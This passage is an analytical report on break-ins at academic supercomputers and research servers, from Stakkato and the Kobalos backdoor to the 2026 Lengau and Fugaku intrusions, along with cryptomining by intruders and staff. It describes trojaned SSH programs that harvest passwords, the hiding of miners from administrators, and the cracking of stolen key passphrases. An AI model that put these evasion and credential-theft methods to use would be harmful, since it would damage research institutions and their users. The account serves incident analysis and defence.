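Much of this had happened before, between 2003 and 2005, when an intruder who called himself Stakkato, perhaps with accomplices, broke into universities, supercomputer centres, military systems and companies. Nixon put the total at more than 1,000 sites in 18 months. Markoff and Bergman wrote of thousands of computer systems, which is compatible with Nixon's figure because a single site can have many compromised machines.

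The break-ins became public in April 2004, when several American supercomputer laboratories acknowledged intrusions on machines connected to the TeraGrid, a fast network that linked them. Stanford concluded that the attacker was deliberately picking academic and high-performance computing sites. On fully patched machines, he used the stolen account to run a password-cracking program, and the slowdown sometimes gave him away. According to eWeek, he also added his own key to a machine's list of accepted keys, so changing the user's password wouldn't have shut him out. Officials at Stanford and the San Diego Supercomputer Center told eWeek that they had caught the intrusions quickly and suffered no permanent damage.

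In *Security breach*, Nixon (2004) told users of NSC in Sweden on 16 June that intruders had been logging in with stolen passwords and in a couple of cases had gained elevated privileges. The passwords had apparently come from people who connected to NSC from compromised computers at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. NSC disabled every account and sent out new passwords on paper.

Six days later the intruder was back. Nixon (2004), in *Yet another intrusion*, reported that the intruder had apparently come in through an account "whose brand new password had been stolen, again". NSC cut itself off from all other networks and examined every machine, and Nixon asked users to check their SSH programs. Most likely, the account's owner had typed the new password on a computer that still had an altered copy of SSH. A centre that cleans its own systems and changes every password can have the new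 ones stolen within days if its users' other machines are still compromised.

The intruder also used this method outside universities, to steal source code from Cisco, which makes much of the equipment that directs internet traffic. In May 2004, security specialists investigating the break-ins at their supercomputer laboratories watched him capture passwords to Cisco's computers, which an authorised user had typed on a compromised machine. The specialists warned Cisco, but the intruder took the code before the company could react, and part of it soon appeared on a Russian website. An expert on the case guessed that he wanted to impress people in online chat rooms.

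That month, investigators also installed surveillance software on the University of Minnesota's network, which the intruder was using as a base. Over two days, they saw him try to break into more than 100 locations. He gained root at more than 50 of them. A success rate of about half suggests that the second step of the chain, from ordinary user to root, was not very difficult in 2004.

The suspect was a 16-year-old from Uppsala. A court convicted him of six cases of data intrusion and gave him a suspended sentence because of his age, with damages of about €20,000. In 2009, American prosecutors indicted a 21-year-old Swede known as Stakkato for his alleged role in the Cisco theft and in intrusions at NASA, including its supercomputing division, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*.

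#### The method after Stakkato

According to Nixon's reconstruction of a break-in at Titan, the University of Oslo's cluster, the intruder installed an altered SSH program on a login node on the evening of 23 June 2011, less than ten minutes after he seems to have gained root. He altered the second login node within three hours and the machine that managed the cluster three weeks later. Nixon was examining the system in August, about seven weeks after the first change.

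Nixon had to infer how the intruder got root access. System records showed a change to one standard program at the moment the intruder began acting as root. A published exploit for a 2010 flaw leaves exactly that trace, and Titan had the flaw. Nixon concluded that the intruder had used this exploit, but called that a good guess. Investigators in 2020 apparently had no comparable trace, or haven't published one.

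Nixon traced the Oslo intruder back to the account of a user at a European astrophysics facility, whose network was full of compromised machines. From there he found three or four large astrophysics sites around the world with the same problem, and then lost the trail. The intrusion had spread through people who worked together. Another 16-year-old was behind a series of intrusions reported at the end of 2011, which ran through Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Korea, Japan and Germany and also hit the Dutch telecoms company KPN.

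The way stolen logins spread does little to show who was behind the 2020 wave, because the method is neither difficult nor distinctive. Two teenagers had already used it across several countries. A spy, a criminal or a bored student would all leave much the same traces until they started on what they had broken in to do.

### Kobalos

In February 2021, nine months after the closures, ESET published a report on malware it called Kobalos. ESET had found the malware on large HPC clusters, at a big Asian internet provider and a North American security company, and on some personal servers. Kobalos is a backdoor, a hidden way back into a machine. It lets its operators read and write files, run commands, and pass their connections through one infected machine to reach another.

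ESET most often found the backdoor built into the SSH program that receives logins. The program behaved normally for ordinary users and opened the backdoor only for a connection with a particular technical feature, after which the operator still needed a private key and a password. Because a cluster has to accept SSH connections, this traffic did not look unusual at the firewall. A single command could also turn any infected server into a control server for the others.

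On most of the infected systems, the operators had also altered the SSH program that users run to connect to other machines, so that it recorded usernames and passwords. According to MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, it also stored the name of the destination machine. ESET thought the stolen logins might partly explain how Kobalos spread. Stakkato had used the same method.

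No evidence links Kobalos to the 2020 wave, although the report's timing and its headline about HPC suggested a connection. The computer security team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and other organisations that defend research networks worked with ESET and told it that Kobalos was in use before the other incidents. Nobody could tie Kobalos to cryptocurrency malware, and the 2020 attacks used different malware and techniques.

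The Kobalos malware was also more sophisticated. ESET wrote that it rarely saw such sophistication in Linux malware, with all the code packed into one function and all the text encrypted. Helling, a self-described amateur, used free tools to figure out how the Munich files mostly worked. The same people may have used both sets of tools, or the 2020 intruders may have obtained logins stolen through Kobalos, but nobody has reported a shared address, file or stolen account that would support either idea. In its white paper, *A wild Kobalos appears*, ESET judged it almost certain that the Kobalos operators chose their targets deliberately, but it couldn't determine what they wanted.

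### The University of Tokyo, March 2026

On 10 March 2026, the University of Tokyo announced an intrusion into a research server in one of its laboratories. The server was not a supercomputer, but the intrusion began much like those on supercomputers. According to AcademicJobs' *Deciphering the University of Tokyo Research Server Intrusion* (2026), an intruder broke into a server outside the university that a collaborating researcher used, stole the researcher's login and used it to enter the laboratory's server. From there, the intruder tried to get into other servers inside and outside the university. Network monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and staff disconnected the server.

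AcademicJobs is a careers website, and Botcrawl's *University of Tokyo Data Breach Confirmed After Attackers Use Stolen Researcher Credentials* (2026) relies on the same announcement, so the two accounts count as one source. They describe the first theft, the login with a legitimate account and the attempt to reach other servers. AcademicJobs doesn't mention root access or say whether any of the attempts on other servers succeeded. The university had not confirmed any leak of personal or sensitive data, and the server mainly processed public datasets.

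The collaborator's login was valid, so the intruder did not have to defeat the university's defences. How he broke into the outside server was still under investigation. Universities routinely give accounts to outside collaborators but seldom have any say in how those people's institutions look after their machines.

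## Cryptomining on research machines by intruders and by authorised users

Some of the intruders of 2020 mined cryptocurrency on the machines they hijacked, according to EGI's security team, though the University of Edinburgh denied that this happened on ARCHER. Researchers and staff with valid accounts have also mined on academic machines. More is known about the money involved in their cases than in the break-ins, because auditors and courts put figures on what the miners earned and what the mining cost.

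### Why intruders mine Monero

Miners compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block, to a cryptocurrency's public record. Each miner combines the block with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a formula whose output nobody can predict. If the output falls below a set target, the miner wins the block and collects newly issued coins. Otherwise the miner tries another number. No known method beats guessing quickly, so a machine's chance of winning depends on its hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second.

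Ordinary processors became uncompetitive for mining Bitcoin years ago, when manufacturers began selling chips that only compute its formula. In the University of Salford's *Dogecoin mining* (2014), a blogger who had tried mining wrote that mining coins of the Bitcoin type without specialist hardware was "simply not viable". Even with a specialist device, the blogger had earned only 134,000 coins in 13 currencies after three weeks, worth 94.5 US cents in total.

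Monero's developers wanted to keep specialised chips from dominating mining. Since late 2019, each guess a miner makes has required running a small, randomly generated program that uses most of what a general-purpose processor can do and needs quick access to about two gigabytes of memory. A specialised chip that did this well would have to be more or less an ordinary processor. Server processors handle these programs much better than GPUs do, and a typical academic cluster in 2020 had thousands of them.

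Monero is also harder to trace than bitcoin. Anyone can follow a bitcoin from one address to the next, but Monero conceals the sender, the recipient and the amount. This matters more to a thief than to a hobbyist, because a thief has to spend the coins without the police tracing him.

### How the 2020 miners divided the work

Compute nodes usually have no direct connection to the outside, so an intruder who wants to mine on them needs a way to send commands in. The mining software must also receive new blocks and send out successful guesses.

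In 2020, the intruders assigned different roles to the machines they had taken over. EGI's security team identified four, which the security company CloudSEK lists in *Malicious crypto miners compromise academic data centers* (2020).

| Role | What the machine did |
|---|---|
| Mining host | Ran a hidden program that mined Monero |
| Relay to the mining server (EGI's "XMR-proxy") | Took traffic from the mining hosts and passed it to other relays, and eventually to the server |
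| SOCKS proxy host | Forwarded the intruders' own traffic, so that they appeared to come from that machine |
| Tunnel host | Gave the intruders a way into private networks, through a stolen account |

The intruders often reached the SOCKS proxy hosts through Tor, a network that hides where a connection started. They logged in to tunnel hosts over SSH and changed the hosts' traffic-forwarding rules so that connections from outside would reach an internal machine.

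Relays are useful to an intruder partly because they make the traffic look normal. Contact with a known mining server is suspicious, but clusters routinely connect to machines at other universities. A centre that blocked the mining server's address would have stopped the miners only if the last relay in the chain was on its own network.

A pool usually runs the mining server. Pools are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the winnings, because a small miner working alone might wait months for a block. CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, notes that pooled mining leaves traces. With many public pools, anyone who knows a miner's payment address can look up its earnings. This wasn't possible for the 2020 attacks, because the server was not a public pool and probably belonged to the attackers, as Cado Security concluded. Neither Cado nor EGI gave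 a figure for the attackers' earnings.

### How miners try to stay unseen

The easiest way to find a miner is to look for unexpectedly high processor use. EGI's team, quoted by Duo, found that the 2020 attackers hid their activity in several ways, including by loading malicious code into the kernel. Because the kernel supplies the list of running programs, such code can leave the miner off it. Loading the code requires root access, but mining doesn't.

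At one or more of the victims, a scheduled task ran the miner only at night. Miners also commonly limit their processor use, according to CERT-EU. CERN's *Incident Report* (2024) describes a later case at an unnamed data centre, where the miners were hidden and disguised as ordinary software, and one was set to run only when nobody was logged in. Staff still noticed an unusually high load on one machine.

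Each of these tricks works against a particular observer. Hiding the program fools an administrator looking at that machine, but the electricity it uses still shows on the meter. Running at night makes colleagues less likely to notice a slow login node, but it helps less on compute nodes, which are supposed to be busy around the clock.

Mining is also hard to hide on a compute node that is already running someone's job. In a large simulation, the nodes typically exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest, so a miner that takes a tenth of one node's time can hold up hundreds of others. Mining on an idle node avoids this delay but causes the jump in power consumption that Kranzlmüller expected LRZ to notice.

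Hiding a miner also reduces its earnings. One that runs at half speed for eight hours a night makes a sixth as many guesses as it would running all day at full speed, and so earns a sixth as much.

### What a machine of Lengau's size would earn

Lengau, the South African machine that intruders broke into in 2026, has about 32,000 processor cores. The income from mining on a machine like this is easy to write down:

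daily income = (machine's hash rate ÷ hash rate of the whole network) × coins issued per day × price of a coin

The first term is the machine's share of all the guessing. Monero's rules currently pay 0.6 coins per block and adjust the difficulty so that a block appears about every two minutes, which comes to 432 coins a day however many people are mining.

The other inputs can be worked out from a real hijacker's mining account. Darktrace's *From Dormant to Dangerous*, an analysis of malware called P2Pinfect, reports that its operator had collected about 71 coins worth roughly £9,660, or about £136 each. The mining pool listed one machine as making 22,000 guesses a second and earning about £15 a month. At that rate of earnings, the whole network would have been making about 2.6 billion guesses a second.

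(At £15 a month, it would have taken the operator more than fifty years to collect 71 coins, so there must have been other machines at some point. This doesn't affect the earnings per guess.)

The speed of each core is an assumption. Suppose it makes 500 guesses a second, which is plausible for an older server processor. Then:

- 32,000 cores make 16 million guesses a second, which is about 0.6% of the network.
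- 0.6% of 432 coins is about 2.6 coins a day.
- At £136 each, this is about £360 a day, or £11,000 a month.

Mining income doubles if the cores are twice as fast. It also rises with the price of the coin, though a higher price tends to attract more miners, which reduces each miner's share.

An income of £11,000 a month is good for an individual but very small for a machine of this size. If each core draws 12 watts, including its share of memory and cooling (another assumption), the machine uses about 280,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The coins would cover the electricity bill only if power cost less than 4p per kilowatt-hour, and most large users pay more. A month on 32,000 cores is about 23 million core-hours, so each core-hour would earn about a twentieth of a penny, while cloud companies usually charge pence.

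A centre that mined Monero on its own machine would probably lose money on the electricity alone. An intruder makes a profit because somebody else pays for the electricity and the machine.

The estimate is close to an upper limit, since it assumes that the intruder has every core, all day, for a month. On a working supercomputer, the intruder would have to compete with researchers or use only idle cores. The 6% of ARCHER2 that was idle in early 2026 would still amount to about 45,000 cores, more than the whole of Lengau, although much of that idle time was probably in gaps between jobs. An intruder who got a tenth of a machine like Lengau, for eight hours a night at half speed, would make less than £200 a month.

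The same arithmetic may explain why the 2020 group could manage with a private server instead of a public pool. A machine that makes 0.6% of the network's guesses wins four or five blocks a day on its own, and one with a tenth of that capacity wins one every two or three days. A hijacker with several clusters can therefore get a steady income alone.

### Authorised users who mined

Authorised users could mine without stealing a login or gaining root, and some did so on a scale that intruders may not have matched. Four cases are reasonably well documented, three of which ended in court or in an official investigation.

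#### The US National Science Foundation, 2014

In the best-documented case, a researcher mined bitcoins on two supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF's inspector general found that he had used more than $150,000 worth of computing time, allocated to NSF-funded research projects, to produce bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000 (NSF OIG, 2014).

One of the NSF centres noticed odd behaviour in a researcher's account one weekend, when the account had an open connection to a site outside the US. Staff cut the connection and considered whether someone had stolen the account. The researcher told them he had started the programs as part of his research, but the centre later worked out that they were mining bitcoins, according to NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021). The centre warned the other NSF centres, and one of them found that he had been mining there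 too, connecting from his home and office computers in another state. His university then found that he had also mined another cryptocurrency, Litecoin, on its computers.

According to both universities' reports, he may have tried to hide what he was doing, for instance by reaching one of the supercomputers through a mirror site in Europe. If this was the foreign connection that the centre noticed, his attempt to hide led to his discovery.

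The centres froze the accounts of his whole research group, and NSF suspended him from all federal funding. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2014) concluded there wasn't enough evidence to establish criminal intent, but recommended that NSF exclude him from funding for three years and recover the costs. NSF eventually settled for a voluntary exclusion and community service.

The researcher had mined about 78 bitcoins, and the government later auctioned the coins from the case. According to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018), the sale returned almost $820,000 to NSF, more than five times what the computing had cost. If the sale covered all 78 coins, they fetched about $10,500 each, compared with little more than $100 when he mined them. The gain came from a lucky rise in the price of bitcoin, so it doesn't show whether the mining was worthwhile at the time.

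#### Harvard, 2014

In February 2014, Harvard withdrew a user's access to its research computing facilities because the user had mined Dogecoin on its Odyssey cluster. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* relied on an internal email. Nextgov's *Harvard supercomputer exploited to mine Dogecoin* (2014) quotes part of that email, in which James Cuff, the assistant dean for research computing, wrote that the operation had been "consuming significant resources" to take part in a mining contest.

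insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014) noted that Odyssey had 14,000 cores, but that it wasn't clear how many of them the user had, how long the mining lasted or what it earned. The Crimson didn't identify the user. The reports are therefore good evidence that the mining happened and of what Harvard did about it, but not of much else.

#### Sarov, 2017 to 2019

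Sarov is a closed Russian city where the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb. In February 2018, reports appeared that engineers at its nuclear research centre had used a supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. According to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018), the centre normally kept the machine offline for security, caught the engineers after they connected it to the internet, and handed them over to the Federal Security Service.

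The city court sentenced three employees in the autumn of 2019. It fined one 450,000 roubles, about $7,000, for illegally accessing computer information and breaking the rules for operating computers (The Moscow Times, 2019). A second received a suspended sentence of four years. The third received three years and three months in a penal colony, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). The court convicted him of the same two offences and of spreading a harmful computer virus. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies at* (2019) reports that he was also fined 200,000 roubles.

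It is less certain that the group mined on one of Russia's most powerful supercomputers, the detail that made the story famous. The Moscow Times wrote that the man who was fined had tried to mine on a supercomputer. Meduza, citing the court's press service, reported that the group used idle work computers through the institute's local network. Both accounts could be true. According to the court materials, the mining caused $17,700 in damage between May and September 2017 and took place mostly at night on unused computers. That is a small sum for five months on a leading supercomputer, and it fits better with ordinary machines or very light use. The reports don't give the value of the coins.

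The sentences were much harsher than in the other cases. The sum involved can't explain the difference, so the reason is probably that this happened at a nuclear weapons laboratory, where connecting a computer to the internet is a much bigger problem than the cost of the electricity.

#### CSIRO, 2018 to 2020

In January 2018, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired an IT contractor to work on data archiving and software support. Within weeks he was mining cryptocurrency on its supercomputers. CSIRO noticed that something was seriously impairing its systems and went to the police, who searched his home in March. iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports that police charged him in May 2019.

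He pleaded guilty to unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment. On 18 September 2020, a Sydney court sentenced him to 15 months, which he could serve in the community, and 300 hours of community service, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). The police estimated that he had mined about A$9,400 in cryptocurrency, at a cost to CSIRO of at least A$76,000. He mined Ethereum and Monero, according to Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty*. People then mined Ethereum mainly on GPUs, so he probably used more than one type of chip.

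The police said his mining had taken computing power away from work on pulsars, medical research and climate modelling.

#### Value mined against cost

| Case | Value of the coins when mined | Cost to the institution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two NSF-funded centres | $8,000–10,000 | Over $152,000 | Voluntary exclusion and community service; no prosecution |
| Harvard | Unknown | Unknown | Loss of access |
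| Sarov | Unknown | $17,700 | A fine, a suspended sentence and a prison sentence |
| CSIRO | About A$9,400 | At least A$76,000 | 15 months, served in the community |

In the two cases with figures for both the institution's loss and the miner's gain, the institution lost between 8 and 19 times what the miner gained. The ratio was higher for the NSF researcher, who was mining bitcoins at about the time that specialist chips were taking over bitcoin mining.

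The cost figures are less reliable than they look. NSF OIG's figure is the value of the machine time the researcher used, which is a fair measure of the loss if other scientists were waiting for it. If the nodes would otherwise have been idle, the loss was mainly electricity. The court in Sarov seems to have counted something closer to the electricity cost, since the computers were unused. None of the figures clearly includes the time staff spent investigating, which can be by far the largest cost when intruders are involved. In November 2018, according to CERT-EU, St Francis Xavier University in Canada shut down all its network systems to stop a mining attack, a disruption unrelated to the value of the processor time.

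The legal outcomes differed partly because prosecutors in each country had to prove different things. The NSF researcher was an authorised user, and investigators didn't find enough evidence of unauthorised access to justify a prosecution. The Australian contractor also had permission to use the machines, but his offence was changing data on them without permission, so his valid login was no defence. A centre can't count on criminal law to deter its own users, and in these cases administrators handled most of the immediate response by closing accounts.

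Almost everything known about these miners comes from cases where an unexpected connection, a slowdown or heavy use of the machine exposed them. A user who mined slowly, within his own allocation and without disturbing anyone, might never have been recorded.

### What mining needs from a machine

Mining needs unusually little besides processing power. Each guess is independent of the others, so nodes don't have to communicate with each other, and a thousand slow machines are as good as a hundred that are ten times as fast. A miner needs a small program, hardly any storage and no research data. It exchanges only a little data, receiving the current block and sending back the occasional successful guess. But it does need a connection to the outside world, which is why the engineers at Sarov had to connect an offline machine.

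Interruptions also matter little to mining. A simulation that stops halfway has to restart from its last saved state or from the beginning, but a miner has no progress to lose, because each guess is equally likely to succeed however long it has been running. If an administrator shuts down half the nodes, the rest keep mining and the intruder's income falls by half. An intruder can therefore choose to mine only at night, at half speed, or on whatever machines happen to be idle across several countries.

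The 2020 mining shows that intruders could collect spare processor time from academic machines. It is poor evidence that they could have run a large coordinated job, such as training a big AI model, which needs many nodes running at the same time and communicating constantly. Nobody has published how many nodes the miners held at once or for how long, and mining did not require any particular number.

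The NSF case comes closer. The researcher used more than $150,000 of computing before anyone stopped him, and because he had a valid account, the scheduler would have accepted a coordinated job from him as readily as a mining job. But he was using somebody's allocation, which was limited. An intruder with a single stolen login would be in much the same position.

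## The 2026 intrusions at Lengau and Fugaku

At the end of May 2026, intruders installed mining software on Lengau, South Africa's national supercomputer. In November, somebody broke into the network behind Fugaku, Japan's most powerful machine, and collected 430 private keys that users had left there. Neither operator has named a culprit. RIKEN, which runs Fugaku, published an hour-by-hour account two days after it shut the machine down. Most European centres told the public far less in 2020.

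### Lengau

South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC), part of the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), runs Lengau for universities, government departments and research institutes across the country. The centre opened the machine in June 2016, so it was ten years old when the intruders got in, which is old for a supercomputer.

Users were the first to notice a problem, reporting poor performance in late May, according to The Citizen, a South African newspaper. The CHPC suspected a break-in and immediately shut down compute nodes. It then wiped the affected nodes, installed a clean copy of their software, and returned them to service. But when CSIR confirmed the breach on 4 June, the whole cluster was offline, and many researchers could not run jobs or access their stored files.

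The newspaper doesn't date each step, so it isn't clear whether the CHPC reopened the nodes and then had to close everything. That sequence would make sense, because re-imaging the compute nodes doesn't clean the login nodes or shared storage, or revoke keys that an intruder has already copied. CSIR's spokesman, Kulani Chauke, said the breach appeared to have affected user credentials and authentication keys, and an intruder who had any of these could still have logged in to a re-imaged node.

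Chauke also said there was no evidence at that stage that anyone had compromised research data. This is weak reassurance so soon after a break-in, because reading a file leaves little trace. It is easier to believe his other assurance, that CSIR's own research data and business systems were safe because they run separately from the cluster.

#### What the minister told parliament

The fullest official account comes from Blade Nzimande, the minister responsible for science, in written answers to an opposition MP, Thembinkosi Mjadu. ITWeb reports that Nzimande confirmed the intruders had accessed parts of the system and installed cryptomining malware. No operator of a named European supercomputer confirmed mining in 2020, so the Lengau case is much better evidence that intruders use national research machines to mine cryptocurrency.

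The mining is the obvious explanation for the slowdown, though nobody has said so officially. The intruder would probably have lasted longer if he had used only idle processors. ITWeb's summary of the minister's reply doesn't include how long the mining lasted, how many nodes it used or what it earned. Even with all 32,000 cores, the intruder would have made only about £11,000 a month, so his profit was almost certainly trivial next to the cost of the closure.

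Nzimande blamed the breach on "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system". Some components were ageing, technically constrained or no longer fully supported by their manufacturers. The University of Bath had the same problem with its Balena supercomputer in 2020.

This explains why an intruder could get far, but not how he first got in. He might have entered directly through a flaw in an old internet-facing service, or used a stolen login and then exploited a flaw in an old operating system to become root. ITWeb reports that Wits University in Johannesburg was among several South African organisations to disclose break-ins in recent months. Lengau serves universities, so a login stolen at one of them is a plausible first step, but no official has linked the incidents.

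#### The remedies and the state of service

Most of the CHPC's remedies either restrict access or improve detection. Stronger access controls, a review of accounts, tighter management of administrator rights and divisions inside the network should make it harder for an intruder to get in and move around. New monitoring should spot whatever gets through, including unusual computing workloads and suspicious logins. The monitoring matters because, as far as anyone has reported, it was users who raised the alarm in May.

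The programme also includes better patching, but this can't do much for components whose makers no longer issue patches. The centre would have to isolate or replace them. ITWeb describes barriers inside the network but no plan to replace Lengau or its oldest parts.

When Mjadu asked whether independent auditors had checked the security upgrades, Nzimande said independent assurance was still under way. He also said that an independent team had helped with the forensic work. That team came from CSIR's own defence and security cluster, so it was independent of the supercomputing centre but not of CSIR, which owns the centre. CSIR has opened an internal review of accountability, which must follow labour procedures, so staff could presumably face disciplinary action.

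Neither CSIR's statement in June nor the minister's reply, as reported, gave a date for full service.

### Fugaku

Fugaku, in Kobe, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022 and ranked ninth at the time of the break-in. It has 158,976 nodes and about 7.6 million processor cores, roughly 240 times as many as Lengau. It is the main computer in HPCI, a national scheme that links the computers and storage of Japanese universities and research institutes over a fast network. Many of Fugaku's users therefore also have accounts on the other machines.

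#### In through the status page

The intruder entered through a public web page that displayed Fugaku's operating status, according to a RIKEN notice of 16 November summarised in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026). Between 10 and 13 November, the intruder moved from this page into the internal network that RIKEN uses to operate the machine. The intruder manipulated several servers there and left malicious programs on some of them.

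A status page shows the public only a few figures about how busy the machine is, but the server that publishes them usually has some connection to the systems that produce them. An attacker who can make that server run his own commands can use that connection. RIKEN hasn't explained exactly how this intruder did it. It evidently thinks a software flaw played a part, since it listed fixing an exploited vulnerability among its repairs, but it didn't name the program.

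At Fugaku, a page that anyone could visit led to the management side. NIST's four-zone design for supercomputers is meant to prevent this by exposing only the access zone to outside networks. The standard precautions for login nodes didn't help, because the intruder didn't need to go through one.

The intruder also obtained a key that gave administrator access to servers making up Fugaku. Yoshihiro Seki, Japan's science minister, told reporters on 17 November that his ministry had learned of the key's loss three days earlier. 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026), which reports his remarks, doesn't specify which servers the key opened. An intruder with such a key can log in as root without first having to escalate his privileges. That would also explain how he read the files of so many users, although RIKEN hasn't said in what order events happened inside the network.

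#### From first alarm to shutdown

According to RIKEN, the contractor that maintains the operations system noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November, two days after the intruder first got in.

| Time | What RIKEN did |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Began investigating with the contractor |
| 13 November, 16:33 | Confirmed the intrusion |
| 13 November, 20:59 | Reported it to the science ministry |
| 13 November, 22:07 | Isolated the system the intruder had entered through |
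| 14 November, 04:30 | Stopped Fugaku's service and blocked access from outside |
| 14 November, 20:20 | Replaced the administrators' keys |
| 15 November, 10:51 | Told the other HPCI organisations |
| 15 November, 16:18 | Emailed users, stopped all jobs and cancelled every user's login key |
| 16 November, 17:55 | Reported to Japan's privacy regulator |

TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack* (2026) reports that RIKEN took Fugaku offline immediately on 13 November. But by RIKEN's own timeline, it isolated the entry point six hours after confirming the intrusion and stopped the service six hours after that. Twelve hours isn't unreasonable for deciding to close a national facility, particularly overnight, but the intruder may have had an administrator's key throughout.

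Jobs apparently kept running for about 36 hours after the shutdown, until RIKEN stopped them on the afternoon of the 15th. ARCHER's operators also let its queue run in 2020.

The delay in telling people outside RIKEN is harder to defend. The other HPCI organisations learned of the break-in about 42 hours after RIKEN confirmed it, and users learned after about 48 hours. In 2020, Bath heard about the ARCHER intrusion on the evening of the day ARCHER closed. Only the users and the operators of the other machines could make the stolen keys useless, and until they heard, the intruder could try them freely. RIKEN may not have known at first, though, that the intruder had taken users' keys.

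#### Personal data of 4,222 Fugaku users and up to 375 RIKYU users

The intruder reached the system that authenticates users, which holds their registration details. In its first notice, RIKEN said he might have taken the names, email addresses and user IDs of up to 4,222 Fugaku users, and only the names and email addresses of up to 375 RIKYU users. RIKYU had begun full service only on 14 October.

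The RIKYU users were affected because RIKEN had registered them in the same authentication system. RIKEN hasn't reported an intrusion into RIKYU itself, which would be much more serious. The first notice did not make clear whether RIKEN had stopped RIKYU as a precaution.

On 20 November, RIKEN issued a second notice. After rechecking its logs, it had found that the intruder also accessed the addresses, affiliations, telephone numbers and other details that Fugaku users gave when they registered. He had seen which type of document each person used to prove their identity, but RIKEN found no sign that he had taken the documents themselves. It knew of no outside misuse. In its first notice, RIKEN had described a leak or a possible leak, but it now said it would act on the assumption that the data had leaked.

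The "other details" could include many kinds of information. RIKEN's rules on handling users' data (RIKEN, 2021) cover information that Japan's export controls require it to consider, such as whether a user, a relative in the same household, or the user's institution or collaborators belong to a military organisation. A foreign intelligence service would find this more useful than telephone numbers. RIKEN hasn't reported that the intruder saw this information, but it didn't rule that out in its second notice.

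#### The 430 private keys

The files taken from users' home directories were probably more valuable to the intruder. RIKEN found traces showing that the intruder had collected and moved 430 private keys that let users log in from Fugaku to supercomputers and cloud services elsewhere. Of these, 233 had no passphrase.

So he could use 54% of the keys as soon as he had copied them, provided that the machines they unlocked still accepted them and required no further authentication. That is about 5.5 unprotected keys per 100 affected Fugaku users. At the same rate, ARCHER's roughly 3,300 users would have left about 180 unprotected keys in 2020. The comparison is rough because one person may own several keys, and some may have been out of use for years.

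Some of the 233 keys probably lacked a passphrase because their owners were careless. Others may have been for programs that log in unattended, as in the automated workflows that KIT's users lost in 2020, and such programs can't type a passphrase.

The count may also understate how many credentials the intruder could use immediately. RIKEN's first notice mentioned access keys, which people and programs use to control cloud services, among the possible losses. The published breakdown of the 430 contains only private keys, with and without a passphrase, so the number of access keys is unknown. Access keys don't normally have a passphrase, and whoever holds one can typically do anything its owner can, which may include renting machines at the owner's expense.

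#### What the owners of the other 197 keys still risk

The intruder now has his own copy of each key file and can guess at its passphrase on his own computers. Nothing locks him out after three wrong attempts, and the owner can't see him trying. How long he needs depends on two things:

time to try every passphrase = number of possible passphrases ÷ guesses per second

The second number depends heavily on the age of the key. The standard SSH software has for years been able to store private keys in a format designed to slow down each guess, and it has done so by default since 2018. The older format lets a graphics card guess very fast. Suppose the intruder manages 1,000 guesses a second against a newer key and a billion against an older one, which is about right for modest equipment.

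| Passphrase | Possibilities | Newer format | Older format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything on a list of common passwords | 10 million | Under 3 hours | A hundredth of a second |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 6.6 years | 3.5 minutes |
| Four words picked at random from a list of 7,776 | 3.7 million billion | 116,000 years | 6 weeks |

On average the intruder would find the passphrase about halfway through the search. A hundred such machines would cut the time to a hundredth, which brings the middle row down to about 24 days even for a newer key. Guessing poses little risk to a long random passphrase on a recent key, but anyone who used a pet's name should assume the intruder already has the key. RIKEN hasn't published how many of the 197 are in the older format, and it can't know how strong the passphrases are.

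Intruders in earlier cases didn't have to guess passphrases, because they altered the SSH program to record them as people typed. RIKEN found malicious programs on some servers but hasn't reported any that did this.

Changing a stolen key's passphrase doesn't help, because the intruder's copy still opens with the old one. RIKEN has cancelled all login keys on Fugaku, but that doesn't protect the machines run by others that the stolen keys open. The owner has to remove the matching public key from every system that accepts it, then create a new key pair. RIKEN is contacting the owners of all 430 keys individually to ask them to do this, whether or not the key had a passphrase.

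RIKEN disclosed in its first notice that the intruder had tried to connect to other systems with some of the stolen credentials, and in its second it mentioned traces of outside connections. It didn't name the systems or make clear whether he got in. TechRadar reports that RIKEN was contacting the operators of other supercomputers so they could check for intrusions, and that it hadn't confirmed any.

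#### Research files

RIKEN said that the intruder may have taken files from home directories, including research data, but that it had found no concrete evidence of research results leaking. The lack of evidence does not rule out a leak. The notice of 20 November added nothing on the subject.

Kranzlmüller's argument that scientists publish their results anyway is weaker for Fugaku than it was for LRZ. Companies that pay for their computing time can keep the results confidential, according to Playtech's *Unul dintre cele mai puternice supercomputere din lume, victima unui incident* (2026), a Romanian article drawing on the business paper Nikkei Asia. The article names the tyre maker Sumitomo Rubber, the steelmaker Nippon Steel and the drug company Tanabe Pharma among the users. These companies don't plan to publish their simulations, which a competitor would want to see. It is unknown whether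 any of their files were in the directories the intruder reached.

#### Motive, and whether AI played a part

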